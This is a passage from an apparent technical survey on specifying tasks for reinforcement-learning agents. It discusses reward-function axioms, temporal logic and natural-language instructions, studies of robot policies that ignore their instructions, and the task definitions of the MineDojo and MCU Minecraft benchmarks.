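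Later work has mostly built on this result. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts it and uses the axioms to argue that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from maximising an objective. This argument concerns the process sense of "open-ended", so it has little bearing on a single request for a house. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is a preference between policies. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different reward functions can express the same preference. They list eleven formal "goal languages" and class eight as more expressive than Markov reward, including temporal logic and programs that produce rewards. Ordinary language isn't on their list, which they describe as incomplete.

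### Houses that nobody can rank

Completeness is the axiom most obviously in doubt for creative work. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that it rules out values people can't compare, such as happiness and justice, and call for other ways of describing goals.

Suppose a judge can't say whether a stone cabin is better than a glass tower. The judge might be indifferent, which completeness allows. To test this, one can improve the cabin slightly, such as by adding a better window. An indifferent judge should now prefer the cabin. If the judge still can't say which is better, the two houses are incomparable, and no utility function or reward function represents the judge's preferences exactly.

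A reward function can express "build a house" even if the judge can't rank some pairs of houses, because the judge only has to decide whether something is a house. A reward of 1 for any house and 0 for anything else is enough. Incomparability matters when the task is to build a *good* house. Even then, there may be a reward function that agrees with every comparison the judge does make, but it will also rank pairs that the judge left unranked, and an agent that maximises it will act on those extra rankings.

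Many judges use several criteria, as Zhang and colleagues did when they scored buildings. Suppose each criterion has its own Markov reward, and some rule combines the resulting values into a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the separate rewards does. Except in degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot express rules such as "go by the worst score" or "put correctness first, and use appearance only to break ties".

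Strict priorities, such as putting correctness before appearance, violate continuity. If any increase in the risk of failing on correctness, however small, outweighs any gain in appearance, then no added probability of failure exactly offsets the gain. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops continuity and keeps the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Utility then becomes a list of numbers, where a later number counts only when all the earlier ones are tied. With a further axiom about how the past affects preferences, each step has a list of rewards instead of one. The paper's main application is safety, where one outcome may be so bad that no benefit justifies any added risk of it.

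### Asking for variety

Someone who asks for a house many times may want a different one each time. Suppose the agent starts every attempt in the same state and chooses between a cabin and a tower, and the desired behaviour is to pick each half the time. If Q(cabin) and Q(tower) are the expected returns after each choice, the value of this policy is

½ Q(cabin) + ½ Q(tower)

A reward can allow an agent to vary what it does, but can't require it to. The mixed policy's value is an average of Q(cabin) and Q(tower), so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. If the mixed policy is optimal, the two values must be equal, and "always build a cabin" is optimal as well. Skalse and Abate make the same point about rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing all three with equal probability the only optimal policy.

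If the state includes the previous building, Alice can reward the agent for building a different one next, and alternating becomes the only optimal behaviour. But an agent that always alternates follows a fixed pattern, so it is as predictable as one that builds only cabins.

Making an agent vary its choices at random requires a different objective. Many learning algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, which grows with how random the policy's choices are. When cabins and towers earn equal returns, the bonus makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one. The bonus isn't a reward function in the sense used so far, because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on what the agent does.

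A preference for random choice also seems to violate the Independence axiom, under which a coin toss between two equally good houses is exactly as good as either house. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) avoids the conflict by applying the axiom to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own randomising. The entropy bonus then follows from the axioms.

### Rewards that nobody can write

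A reward function can exist even if nobody can write it down. A plot of 10 × 10 × 10 blocks, each either wood or air, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, or about 10³⁰¹, and a reward for "build a house" has to separate the houses from the rest. A short rule such as "four walls, a roof and a door" would reject a round house and accept a large box with a door in it. Fixing errors like these requires adding more and more exceptions to the rule.

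The existence proofs don't help a designer turn a sentence into a reward function. Constructing the reward for a single policy requires the finished policy. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues requires a complete model of the environment and a description of the task in terms of policies or trajectories, neither of which a sentence provides. They also prove that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but none that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

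Skalse and Abate discuss a simple instruction that no single ordinary reward function can express in all environments: "you should always be able to return to the start state". The instruction concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it ever goes back. A designer can write a reward function for it in any one environment, but only by working out every state from which the agent can get back. In Minecraft, the designer would have to repeat this work for every new map. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people specify tasks for environments they don't know.

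Writing a reward function by hand is practical for milking a cow, but for building a house, the usual alternatives are to learn a reward from examples or to have a judge evaluate the result.

### When people disagree

Disagreement between people is a separate problem, because each person may have a perfectly good reward function. Skalse and Abate note that their result on combining criteria resembles the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about combining a group's preferences. Applied to people instead of criteria, their result implies that if a single Markov reward represents the group's ranking of policies, a weighted sum of the members' rewards does too. The result doesn't determine the weights, which people would argue about.

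Suppose one judge gives 1 to cabins and 0 to towers, and another does the reverse. If the reward weights their scores 0.6 and 0.4, the optimal agent builds only cabins. With equal weights, any mix of the two is equally good. If the group instead wants to maximize the lower of the two judges' average scores, the only optimal policy is to build each type half the time, which gives both judges an average of 0.5. Because no other policy is optimal, no Markov reward on the same states can express the group's goal.

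### Which reading fits which task

The claim that "build a house" has no reward is most plausible if it means that people can't write one by hand. The stronger claim, that no reward function exists, holds in narrower cases, such as when a judge has favourites that can't be compared or an instruction demands random variety. Disagreement matters more when an instruction asks for quality as well as a result. The last column of the table is a judgement, since the theorems don't address it.

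| Instruction | Does a reward function exist? | Can someone write it by hand? | Would people agree on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "get some wool" | yes | yes | yes |
| "shear the sheep" | yes, if the state or the reward keeps track of how the agent got the wool | yes | yes |
| "always be able to return to the start" | yes, but a different one may be necessary for each environment | only in small, known environments | largely |
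| "build a house" | yes, given a judge who can recognise houses | not practically | in clear cases |
| "build the best house you can" | an exact one only if the judge's preferences satisfy the axioms, including completeness | no | probably not |
| "choose at random between a cabin and a tower" | no Markov reward makes this the only optimal behaviour | no, but an entropy bonus can do it | yes |

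## Why tasks are stated in free-form language

A designer who can't write a reward function for "build a house" can still describe the task in a sentence. Other alternatives to reward code include a picture of the goal, a video of someone doing the task, and a formula in a formal logic. These options are easiest to compare on a task that all of them can at least partly express, such as "shear a sheep, then return to the house".

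### One task in five forms

Reward code for this task needs a memory, because being in the house counts only after the shearing. Let kₜ be 1 if the agent has sheared a sheep by step t, and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

rₜ = 1 if kₜ = 1 and the agent is in the house, otherwise 0

and the attempt ends as soon as the agent earns it. This is exact, but someone has to write the code that detects shearing and define "in the house", perhaps as a range of coordinates, which would differ from map to map. The reward is also sparse. For "shear a sheep" alone, Fan and colleagues wrote a dense reward like the one for milking a cow, and the longer task would need another term for the walk home.

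In a goal state for this task, the agent is in the house with wool in its inventory, but an agent that killed the sheep for its wool would reach the same state. A goal image, such as a screenshot taken inside the house, may show only a wall, and it also specifies details that don't matter, such as the time of day. To make a goal image for "build a house", someone would first have to build or draw a house, and the agent would then have to copy that particular house.

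A demonstration video shows both steps in the right order, including the use of the shears. But it also shows a particular sheep and route home, and the agent has to work out that neither matters. Video is better than text for things that are hard to describe. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports that text often couldn't explain what a key does in a complex action game, so ByteDance's agent, which plays many games with a keyboard and mouse, is given short clips of key presses and their effects. Some Minecraft agents take a video clip as their entire instruction.

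*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. F φ means that φ is true now or at some later step, X φ that φ is true at the next step, and G φ that φ is true from now on. If *sheared* is true at the step when the agent shears a sheep, and *home* is true whenever it is in the house, the task is

F(sheared ∧ X F home)

where ∧ means "and". At some step the agent shears a sheep, and at some step after that it is in the house. Adding G ¬killed, where ¬ means "not", forbids killing any animal. A program can check a finished attempt against the formula, but someone has to write detectors for *sheared*, *home* and *killed*. For "build a house" the formula is simply F house, and all the difficulty moves into the detector for *house*.

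The English version has eight words, takes no programming and works on any map. But a program can't check an attempt against it directly. The table gives rough judgements of how the five compare.

| Specification | Precision | Effort for a new task | Coverage | Can a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward code | exact | programming, often with tuning | whatever someone can compute from the simulator's state | yes |
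| Goal state or image | exact or too specific about the end, with nothing about how to get there | someone must produce the state or image | outcomes only | yes for a state; an image needs a measure of similarity |
| Demonstration video | detailed, but essentials and accidents are mixed | someone must perform the task | anything people can perform and record | only with a learned comparison |
| LTL formula | exact, given the detectors | a formula and any missing detectors | the order and timing of detectable events | yes |
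| Sentence | loose | seconds | almost anything people can describe | only after someone adds a check or a judge |

### The case for language

Language has an open vocabulary. A goal format with fields for an item and a quantity can express "get two wool" but not "race by riding a pig", one of MineDojo's creative tasks. A player can also write a sentence without knowing how to program or how the simulator stores its data.

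Sentences are also built from reusable parts. Anyone who understands "hunt a cow" and knows what a pig is also understands "hunt a pig". An agent may or may not learn to combine the parts in the same way. Fan and colleagues took an agent trained on 12 tasks, including hunting cows and sheep and fighting spiders, and gave it two new instructions. It succeeded at "hunt pig" in 1.3% of attempts and at "harvest spider string" in 1.6%. Pigs had been present during its training, but only as distractors. After further training on the new tasks, its success rates rose to 46.0% and 36.5%, compared with 0.0% and 12.5% for agents given the same amount of training on these tasks from scratch. Training on the earlier tasks therefore helped the agent learn the new ones, but was not enough for it to reliably follow a new combination of familiar words.

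The last argument concerns *grounding*, the connection between words and the things they refer to. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) repeat Stevan Harnad's comparison of a system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. T = (L, M) doesn't even include a dictionary. But people post Minecraft videos in which they describe what they are doing, and they do so in ordinary language, not temporal logic. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 of these videos, with 2.2 billion words of transcript aligned in time with the picture. A model can learn from them what sheep and shearing look like.

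### Ambiguity and missing detail

The instruction "Shear a sheep, then return to the house" does not specify which sheep to shear, which house to go to if there are two, or whether the agent may break a fence on the way. "Return" might also imply that the agent has to start from the house.

Anyone who writes a success check has to settle questions that the prompt leaves open. For "hunt a sheep", Fan and colleagues end the attempt as soon as the agent kills any animal. An agent that kills a cow first therefore fails, even though the prompt doesn't rule out killing other animals before the sheep.

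People also differ in what they mean by ordinary words. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Each person assumed that others shared their meaning. Someone who asks for a house may likewise picture something quite different from the person who judges the result.

### When agents ignore the instruction

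Stating a task clearly in language helps only if the agent uses the instruction. If every scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the scene alone determines what to do, so a policy that ignores the instruction fits the data as well as one that uses it. Such a policy also scores well on any benchmark with the same scene-instruction pairs.

Researchers can detect this by rewording the instruction, removing it or swapping it for another. Most of the recent tests involve robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which are image-and-text models further trained to output control actions. Many use LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as putting salad dressing in a basket. A policy that follows instructions should still succeed when the wording changes, fail when the instruction is missing and the scene allows several tasks, and do something different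 when the instruction names another task.

Testing a policy only with reworded instructions can be misleading, because a policy that ignores its instructions will do equally well however they are worded. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and found that rewritten instructions lowered success by 25.3 percentage points on average, less than most of the other changes they tried, such as moving the camera. Some of this robustness may come from ignoring the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the sturdiest models, did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank, and success fell almost to zero when the researchers changed the target object.

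*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how removing the instruction affects performance on each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA-OFT and another VLA, π0.5.

| Task group | What distinguishes the tasks | OpenVLA-OFT, with → without instruction | π0.5, with → without instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | the target, which comes with its own set of other objects | 98.4% → 98.2% | 98.2% → 56.6% |
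| Spatial | where the objects start | 97.6% → 83.2% | 98.8% → 68.2% |
| Long | longer tasks with several steps | 94.5% → 85.0% | 92.4% → 71.6% |
| Goal | only the instruction, since all ten tasks share one scene | 97.9% → 10.0% | 98.0% → 10.2% |

OpenVLA-OFT needs its instruction only in the Goal group, where the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. A third model, π0, depended much more on language and fell to between 3.4% and 28.0% in every group. The problem also appears in a benchmark besides LIBERO, RoboCasa. *LangForce* (2026) trained a model without any instructions, and it succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 RoboCasa tasks, against 47.8% for a version trained with them.

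Swapping the instruction is a stricter test, because the agent has to do something it can do but wouldn't do by habit. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new, feasible instructions for LIBERO scenes. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new task in 0.4% of attempts and the old one in 78.6%. For π0.5 the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Fang and colleagues also removed the old task's object from one set of scenes, which raised three models' average success on the new tasks from 20% to 40%. The models therefore had some ability to follow the new instructions, but the familiar object distracted them.

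Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same with real robots. When they changed the instruction to name a different object within the robot's reach, π0.5 completed the task with that object in 5.8% of trials and with the original object in 74.2%. For another model, GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. Yet simple classifiers could identify the newly named object from the models' internal activity with high accuracy, so the models had encoded the instruction even though it did not determine which object they picked up.

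Xie and Alanwar show that the same type of model can follow instructions almost perfectly or not at all. When they swapped instructions, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new one in 97% of attempts in the Goal group but in only 0 to 1% in the Object group. A single policy trained on all four groups gave nearly the same results, so the difference doesn't come from comparing separately trained models. In the Object group, π0.5 did the new task 28% of the time, the old one 30% and neither 42%. Other studies measured lower rates for π0.5 on similar tasks in simulation, with Fang and colleagues reporting 5.8% and Jiang, Cao and colleagues 11.5%, so the rate probably depends on which instructions are substituted and how the model was trained.

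This suggests that agents learn to use an instruction when they need it. Xie and Alanwar tried to confirm the cause by painting a coloured square on the training images for the Goal tasks, with a different colour for each task. The policy could have identified the task from the square and ignored the sentence, but it still followed 92% of swapped instructions, compared with 93% without the squares. They think the model could already use language from its earlier training, so it didn't need to learn the colours. A policy can therefore ignore the instruction when the scene reveals the task, but it won't necessarily do so.

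### When a change of wording matters

Policies that do use the instruction may depend on its exact wording. OpenVLA, the older model on which OpenVLA-OFT is based, learns each LIBERO task from a single sentence. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaced that sentence with a paraphrase, and OpenVLA's success rate on the Spatial tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6%. The success rates of newer models fell much less, and only on the Goal tasks, where they needed the instruction.

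Li and colleagues tried giving OpenVLA three paraphrases at once and executing the action closest to the others, but this reached only 53.2%. Further training on paraphrased instructions removed the loss, while the same amount of extra training on the original sentences left a gap of 32 points. The retrained model still relied on its instruction as much as before, so it hadn't become robust by ignoring it.

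The experiment also shows that it is hard to reword an instruction without changing the task. A language model had approved all the paraphrases as equivalent, but one of the researchers judged that 32% of them changed the task. The measured losses were similar on the remaining paraphrases.

Object names seem to be a particular weakness. Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which kept every reference to an object intact, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Goal tasks by 10.4 points. Paraphrases in LIBERO-Para, a separate benchmark that also varies object names, lowered the same model's score by about 33 points. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports that models with 97–99% success on the original Goal instructions fall to 46–76% on LIBERO-Para, and that its own method reaches 81.1%. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on LIBERO-Para ranged from 51% to 82%, and the models that performed best with new wording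 were not the ones that performed best with visual changes.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) examines how changing the instruction affects the motions that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predict. For both models, the predicted motions changed a lot when the instruction was empty or a direction was reversed, such as "left" for "right". They changed comparatively little when a more general word replaced a specific one ("fruit" for "apple"), which is desirable if the meaning stays clear. But they also changed little when the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, which made the task impossible.

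### Making the instruction matter

One remedy works without retraining. Fang and colleagues compute the action a model would take with the instruction, a_cond, and the action a policy would take from the image alone, a_uncond, and then execute

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond)

With ω = 1 this is the model's usual action. A larger ω exaggerates the difference the instruction makes. Using a separately trained image-only policy for a_uncond raised π0.5's success on the new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%, but the model still did the old task more often, in 36.2% of attempts.

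Another approach is to change the training data so that the agent needs the text to act correctly. The agent in *Game-TARS* tended to press the space bar to jump even when the prompt assigned jumping to another key. *Game-TARS* therefore reassigned keys at random during training and gave the new assignments in the prompt, so the agent could find the right key only by reading the prompt.

In some of MineDojo's animal tasks, the agent could identify the task without reading the prompt. It starts with a bucket for milking and shears for shearing, so the equipment reveals the task if the agent can see it on the screen. Only "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep" start with the same diamond sword. Fan and colleagues' agents trained with MineCLIP succeeded in 83.5% of attempts at hunting cows and 8.1% of attempts at hunting sheep. An agent that hunted cows whatever the prompt would produce a gap like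 this, but so could a weaker reward signal for sheep. Swapping the two prompts would help distinguish these explanations.

### Clarifying a request before acting

Better training can make an agent pay attention to its instruction, but it can't supply details the instruction lacks. *MineNPC-Task* (Mohan Doss, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent ask for the missing details. Its authors collected 44 requests from experienced Minecraft players during play, such as "Harvest 5 wheat" and "Build a simple house with roof at build_spot", and turned them into templates with explicit preconditions.

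The agent turns each request into a short plan, usually of three to five subtasks. Each subtask has a name, a list of earlier subtasks it depends on, the parameters it requires, a success criterion and a clarifying question, which the agent asks only if a required parameter is missing. For example, when a player asks for a pickaxe and several are available, the agent asks whether to bring the iron or the diamond one. It stores the answer for similar requests.

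In this format, the sheep task might have two subtasks. The first is to shear a sheep, and its success criterion could be that the agent has used the shears and gained wool. The second is to go to the house. It depends on the first, because the instruction says "then", and it requires a location. If the agent knows of two houses, it asks which one the player means instead of guessing.

Mohan Doss and colleagues tested the system with eight players. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to plan and write the code that controls the character. The agent had to play by the game's ordinary rules, without teleporting or looking up distant parts of the map. It failed at 71 of 216 subtasks, or 33%. The failures they list by type total only 52, of which 24 were errors in the code or its execution. Unclear language caused at least 13 failures, even though the agent could ask questions. Seven of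 these came from misunderstanding unclear requests and six from references such as "the block I'm looking at". Five of the eight players completed a task that had failed earlier, for example by simplifying the goal or giving coordinates.

The study didn't test a version of the agent that couldn't ask questions, so it doesn't show how many failures the questions prevented. The checks are also less exact than the term "machine-checkable" suggests. The published validator is a prompt that tells a language model to give a verdict, with a confidence score from 0 to 10, based on changes in the agent's inventory and position, nearby blocks and recent chat. The language model makes this judgment even for requests such as "Harvest 5 wheat", where a program could count the wheat.

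## How MineDojo defines its tasks

MineDojo divides its tasks into programmatic tasks, where a program can check success (for example, by counting wheat), and creative tasks, where it can't easily do so (for example, because it would have to recognise a house). Both kinds run in the same simulator.

### The simulator

Fan and colleagues built the simulator on MineRL, an earlier Minecraft research platform. Each task in MineRL's competition had its own observations and actions, but MineDojo uses the same ones for every task, so a single agent can attempt all of them. The simulator also gives agents access to all three of the game's worlds: the Overworld, where players normally begin; the Nether, a fiery underworld reached through a portal; and the End, where the Ender dragon lives.

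Besides the screen image, inventory, health, location and nearby blocks, the agent observes its equipment, the direction it is facing, the source of any damage, and whether a crafting table or furnace is close by. Fan and colleagues supply this information to match what human players know, but the cube of nearby blocks includes those behind the agent, which a player would have to turn round to see.

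Besides lidar, the privileged observations include block readings, which MineDojo's documentation also lists as ordinary observations. Users can enlarge the cube these readings cover beyond 3 × 3 × 3 blocks, so presumably the small cube is ordinary and a larger one is privileged.

At each step the agent takes a *compound* action, made up of one movement or camera action and, optionally, one functional action: use, drop, attack, craft, equip, place or destroy. Some functional actions need an argument, such as which recipe to craft or which inventory slot to equip from. In the software, an action is a list of eight numbers, and the camera has 25 settings in each of two directions. The agent crafts a pickaxe with a single choice from a list of recipes, whereas a human player has to drag the materials into a grid.

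Fan and colleagues gave their agents a much smaller set of 89 actions in their own experiments. Of these, 81 turned the camera, six moved the body, and the other two were "use" and "attack". The agents couldn't craft anything, so they couldn't do any of the tasks about making tools.

Users can set up the world before an attempt begins. MineDojo's *Simulation Customization* options include the starting inventory, weather, time of day and location. Users can also place things near the agent. For example, MineDojo's documentation describes a diamond-mining task with a sheep within three blocks of the agent and extra diamond ore within ten.

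In the notation of Markov decision processes, these settings determine the initial state distribution ρ. One setting, the "fast reset", can make ρ change between attempts. It kills the character and restarts it in the old world, and it is the default for creative tasks because generating a new world is slow. MineDojo's code includes a warning that trees felled in one attempt will still be missing in the next, and that a chosen starting health applies only to the first attempt. Similarly, an agent asked to build a house may start near what it built in earlier attempts.

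### The two definitions

Fan and colleagues define a programmatic task as a list of five things:

T = (G, 𝒢, I, f_S, f_R)

G is the goal, an English sentence that corresponds to the instruction l. The script letter 𝒢 is guidance, meaning hints or step-by-step advice. I is the initial conditions of the agent and the world. The success criterion f_S maps the state at step t to 1 for success or 0 for failure, and f_R is an optional dense reward, which maps the state to a number. A creative task has only the first three:

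T = (G, 𝒢, I)

The table shows a real task of each kind. The guidance for milking a cow comes from a version of the task in MineDojo's tutorial with the prompt "obtain milk from a cow". The other guidance comes from Fan and colleagues' experiments.

| Element | Programmatic task | Creative task |
|---|---|---|
| G, goal | "milk a cow" | "Build a Haunted House with zombie inside" |
| 𝒢, guidance | find a cow, then right-click it with an empty bucket | pick a dark, spooky place; build the basic structure; add creepy windows and doors; decorate the inside; add the zombie |
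| I, initial conditions | an empty bucket, with a cow, a sheep and a pig nearby | no particular inventory, position or weather by default |
| f_S, success criterion | 1 if the agent has collected milk, otherwise 0 | none |
| f_R, dense reward | a little for each new record of closeness to the cow, and 200 for the milk | none |

The guidance comes from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, and some of it is wrong. One suggestion for the haunted house is to find a ready-made zombie in a resource pack, but resource packs are downloads that change the game's graphics, and an agent can't install them. The guidance for defeating the Ender dragon places the dragon in the Nether instead of the End. Fan and colleagues didn't use the guidance in their experiments. They suggest that a later agent could earn a reward for each step in turn, but it would then also earn rewards for steps that don't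 help complete the task.

As written, f_S depends only on the current state, which raises the sheep-and-wool problem again. The code is somewhat more flexible. Its success function receives information from the start of the attempt, the current information and the number of steps taken, so a check can distinguish milk the agent has collected from milk it already had. The function doesn't receive information from the steps in between, so the check can't determine how the agent got the milk unless the current information includes a running record.

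Only a small number of tasks have a dense reward, because each one takes careful work. To hunt a cow, for example, the agent has to chase an animal that runs away when hit. The reward for this is

rₜ = 5 × (1 if the agent lands a valid hit, otherwise 0) + max(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ, 0) + 200 × (1 if the agent has killed the cow, otherwise 0)

where dₜ is again the agent's shortest distance to the cow so far. After every hit the record resets, so the agent can earn rewards for catching up again. Without the reset, a cow that fled after the first hit would give the agent nothing to learn from until it came closer than ever before.

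Programmatic tasks without a dense reward still have a success function, f_S, and the simulator turns success into a reward. Only the creative half of the suite has no reward, and even there the software still has to return a value. In MineDojo's code for creative tasks, the reward function returns 0 at every step and the success function always returns "false". Formally, this makes each creative task an MDP whose reward is always zero, under which every policy is optimal, rather than an MDP without a reward. The success rate taken directly from the simulator is therefore zero for every agent on every creative task.

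### Where the tasks came from

Fan and colleagues generated the 1,581 programmatic goals by filling in templates. The counts and rewards in the table come from the *Benchmarking Suite* page of MineDojo's documentation.

| Category | Tasks | What varies | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 2 | whether the agent starts with a weapon and food | 1 for each day survived, 100 for success |
| Harvest | 895 | the item and quantity to collect, starting inventory, terrain, weather and light | on success only |
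| Tech Tree | 213 | the tool or armour to make, and the level of tools the agent starts from | 1 for obtaining the item, 10 for using it |
| Combat | 471 | the opponent, equipment, terrain, and day or night | on success only |

For Harvest and Combat, MineDojo takes every combination of the varying elements and removes impossible ones, such as growing certain plants in a desert. Collecting wool alone accounts for at least four tasks, since the agent may or may not start with shears and may or may not have a sheep nearby. These tasks differ a lot in difficulty, because an agent with shears and a nearby sheep only has to walk up and shear it, while an agent with neither has to find the materials for shears, make them and then search for a sheep. But they share one goal, so the suite has far fewer than 1,581 distinct goals.

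The success criterion sometimes includes a requirement that is not in the prompt. One Survival prompt, "survive as long as possible given a sword and some food", doesn't specify how long the agent must survive to succeed, but the criterion requires a fixed number of days. In Tech Tree tasks, the agent succeeds only when it uses the item. If the prompt is "find material and craft a wooden sword", an agent that makes the sword and stops hasn't met the criterion, even though it has followed the prompt.

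The 1,560 creative tasks have three sources. Fan and colleagues wrote 216. Another 1,042 come from YouTube tutorials, which they found by searching for playlists with phrases such as "Minecraft Guide". An annotator first saw only each video's title and took a few seconds to accept or reject it as a possible task. If it was accepted, an annotator could then watch the whole video, mark where the task began and ended, and turn the title or description into a goal. GPT-3 generated the remaining 302 when prompted with examples of the others, including one for a replica of the Eiffel Tower made of iron blocks.

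Tasks from YouTube have no written guidance, because Fan and colleagues considered the video's narration sufficient. 𝒢 is therefore empty for two thirds of the creative tasks unless someone extracts it from the video. However, each of these tasks comes with a pointer to a recording of a player working on it. The recording for "make an automated mining machine" lasts about eight minutes.

The last task, the *playthrough*, is in a category of its own. The agent starts with nothing in a new world and has to defeat the Ender dragon. This is technically a programmatic task, since the simulator can detect when the dragon is dead, but it is far longer than the others. The time limit is 115,200 steps, or eight hours at four actions per second. According to MineDojo's documentation, human players need roughly eight hours, while Fan and colleagues write that an ordinary player may need many days.

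With the playthrough, the suite has 3,142 tasks, though MineDojo's package page lists 3,131 for the released software. For researchers who want a smaller set, Fan and colleagues picked 64 starter tasks, half programmatic and half creative. They used their own knowledge of the game to label half of each kind "standard" and half "difficult", and they recommend 100 attempts at each task.

Fan and colleagues also published three collections of Minecraft material from the internet: 33 years of YouTube video; 6,735 pages from the Minecraft Wiki, including recipes and tutorials; and more than 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. Their experiments used only the videos, to train the reward model MineCLIP. The wiki could help an agent plan, and the Reddit posts could help train a language model to write plans, but the researchers left both ideas to others.

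### Why finding an ocean counts as creative

The creative category includes building and decorating tasks, but also "find a nether portal" and "find an ocean". Finding an ocean takes no imagination, and people would rarely disagree about whether an agent had done it. Fan and colleagues classed these tasks as creative because the simulator doesn't record where the oceans and portals are in a randomly generated world. A program could search the world block by block, but this would be too slow.

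The category a task belongs to therefore depends on which data the simulator provides, and that can change. MineDojo's tutorial lists a number identifying the agent's current terrain among the basic observations. A program could mark "find an ocean" as complete when this number changes to the one for ocean. The check would take almost no effort, but it would be imperfect, since an agent standing on the beach has found the ocean without being in it. The portal task ends with the agent entering the Nether, which should also change the terrain number.

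"Build a haunted house" is different, because even a complete list of the blocks in the world wouldn't settle whether some of them form a haunted house. The creative category thus includes both tasks that lack a success check because the simulator doesn't report the relevant fact and tasks that lack one because nobody can write the rule. Only the second group is open-ended in the sense of having no fixed target. The four creative tasks in Fan and colleagues' main experiments are the ocean task, the portal task, digging a hole, and laying carpets on a floor. All four are much closer to "get some wool" than to "build a house", so good results on them are weak evidence about open-ended tasks.

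### Duplicates and impossible requests

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, found three faults in MineDojo's task list. Some tasks are duplicates, such as number 1236, "build a nether portal", and number 699, "make a nether portal". Only the programmatic tasks are "executable". Many creative tasks are too hard even for human players, such as building a working calculator out of redstone or a transport system for a city.

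The tasks clearly include duplicates, although Zheng and colleagues give examples rather than a count. Their other two complaints need qualifying. Creative tasks do run in MineDojo's simulator, but without a reward, a success check or, by default, useful starting materials. Two thirds of the creative tasks come from videos of people doing them, so most of these are presumably possible, though they may be too difficult for an ordinary player to finish in a reasonable time. Another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, "Build a life-sized replica of your house", makes sense only as a request from one person to another, because an agent has no house to copy.

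Zheng and colleagues' own benchmark, MCU (Minecraft Universe), is built from 3,452 *atomic tasks*, by analogy with the small, separate tests that programmers write for parts of a program. An atomic task specifies only a goal, such as "mine stone", not the tools, place or weather. The goals come from MineDojo and other benchmarks, the Minecraft Wiki, brainstorming with players and language models, and the game's data. For example, each item the game lists as craftable becomes a "craft" task. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates, goals that combined several atomic tasks, and goals too hard for human players, including complex buildings and automated redstone circuits. This makes the list more usable but removes some of the most open-ended requests.

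Each goal g has its own distribution of starting states, P(s₀|g). This fills a gap in the formulation T = (L, M), in which all instructions share a single ρ. The language model GPT-4o generates the starting states in several steps:

1. It receives the goal and some worked examples, and lists what the task requires.
2. It writes game commands that supply these things, with more materials than necessary in case it has miscounted, and adds a few irrelevant items as distractions.
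3. It checks its own answer. If the goal is to hunt a sheep and the commands create only cows, it has to try again.
4. The simulator runs the commands, and any error messages go back to the model for another attempt.

In one worked example, the goal is to trade for an iron helmet. The agent starts with ten emeralds and a villager who sells armour, along with two armour stands and 64 diamonds that it doesn't need. For the open-ended task "decorate the cave", the agent starts with everything it needs: torches, poppies, flower pots, item frames and dye.

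The simulator can confirm that the commands run, but whether the task is then possible depends largely on the language model's judgement. Supplying the materials also changes what the task measures. In MCU, an agent asked to mine diamonds may start with an iron pickaxe and diamond ore nearby, so the attempt tests mining rather than the long preparation it normally requires.

The same goal can have an easy and a hard version. In the easy version of "sleep in bed", the bed stands in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, the agent and the bed are inside a house with other objects, and the agent has to pick out the bed. An agent that has learned to click on whatever is in front of it can pass the easy version and fail the hard one.

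Longer tasks join atomic ones with "and" or "or", or add conditions such as "from scratch" (without any starting tools). Joining two of the 3,452 goals with "and" gives almost six million combinations. Most combinations are arbitrary, and some are ambiguous, such as "Find melon AND mine lodestone OR craft a wooden pickaxe". An agent that only crafts the pickaxe succeeds if the pickaxe is an alternative to both other goals, but fails if it is an alternative only to mining lodestone. A formal language would use brackets to show which reading is meant.

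In MCU, a vision-language model scores video of every attempt, so tasks aren't divided by whether a program can check them. MCU's agents also get less information than MineDojo's, since they see only the screen. They act through the game's ordinary keyboard and mouse controls, which makes crafting much harder than choosing a recipe from a list. To compare agents, Zheng and colleagues offer a standard set of 80 atomic and 20 combined tasks, each in an easy and a hard version.

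### Knowledge of the game

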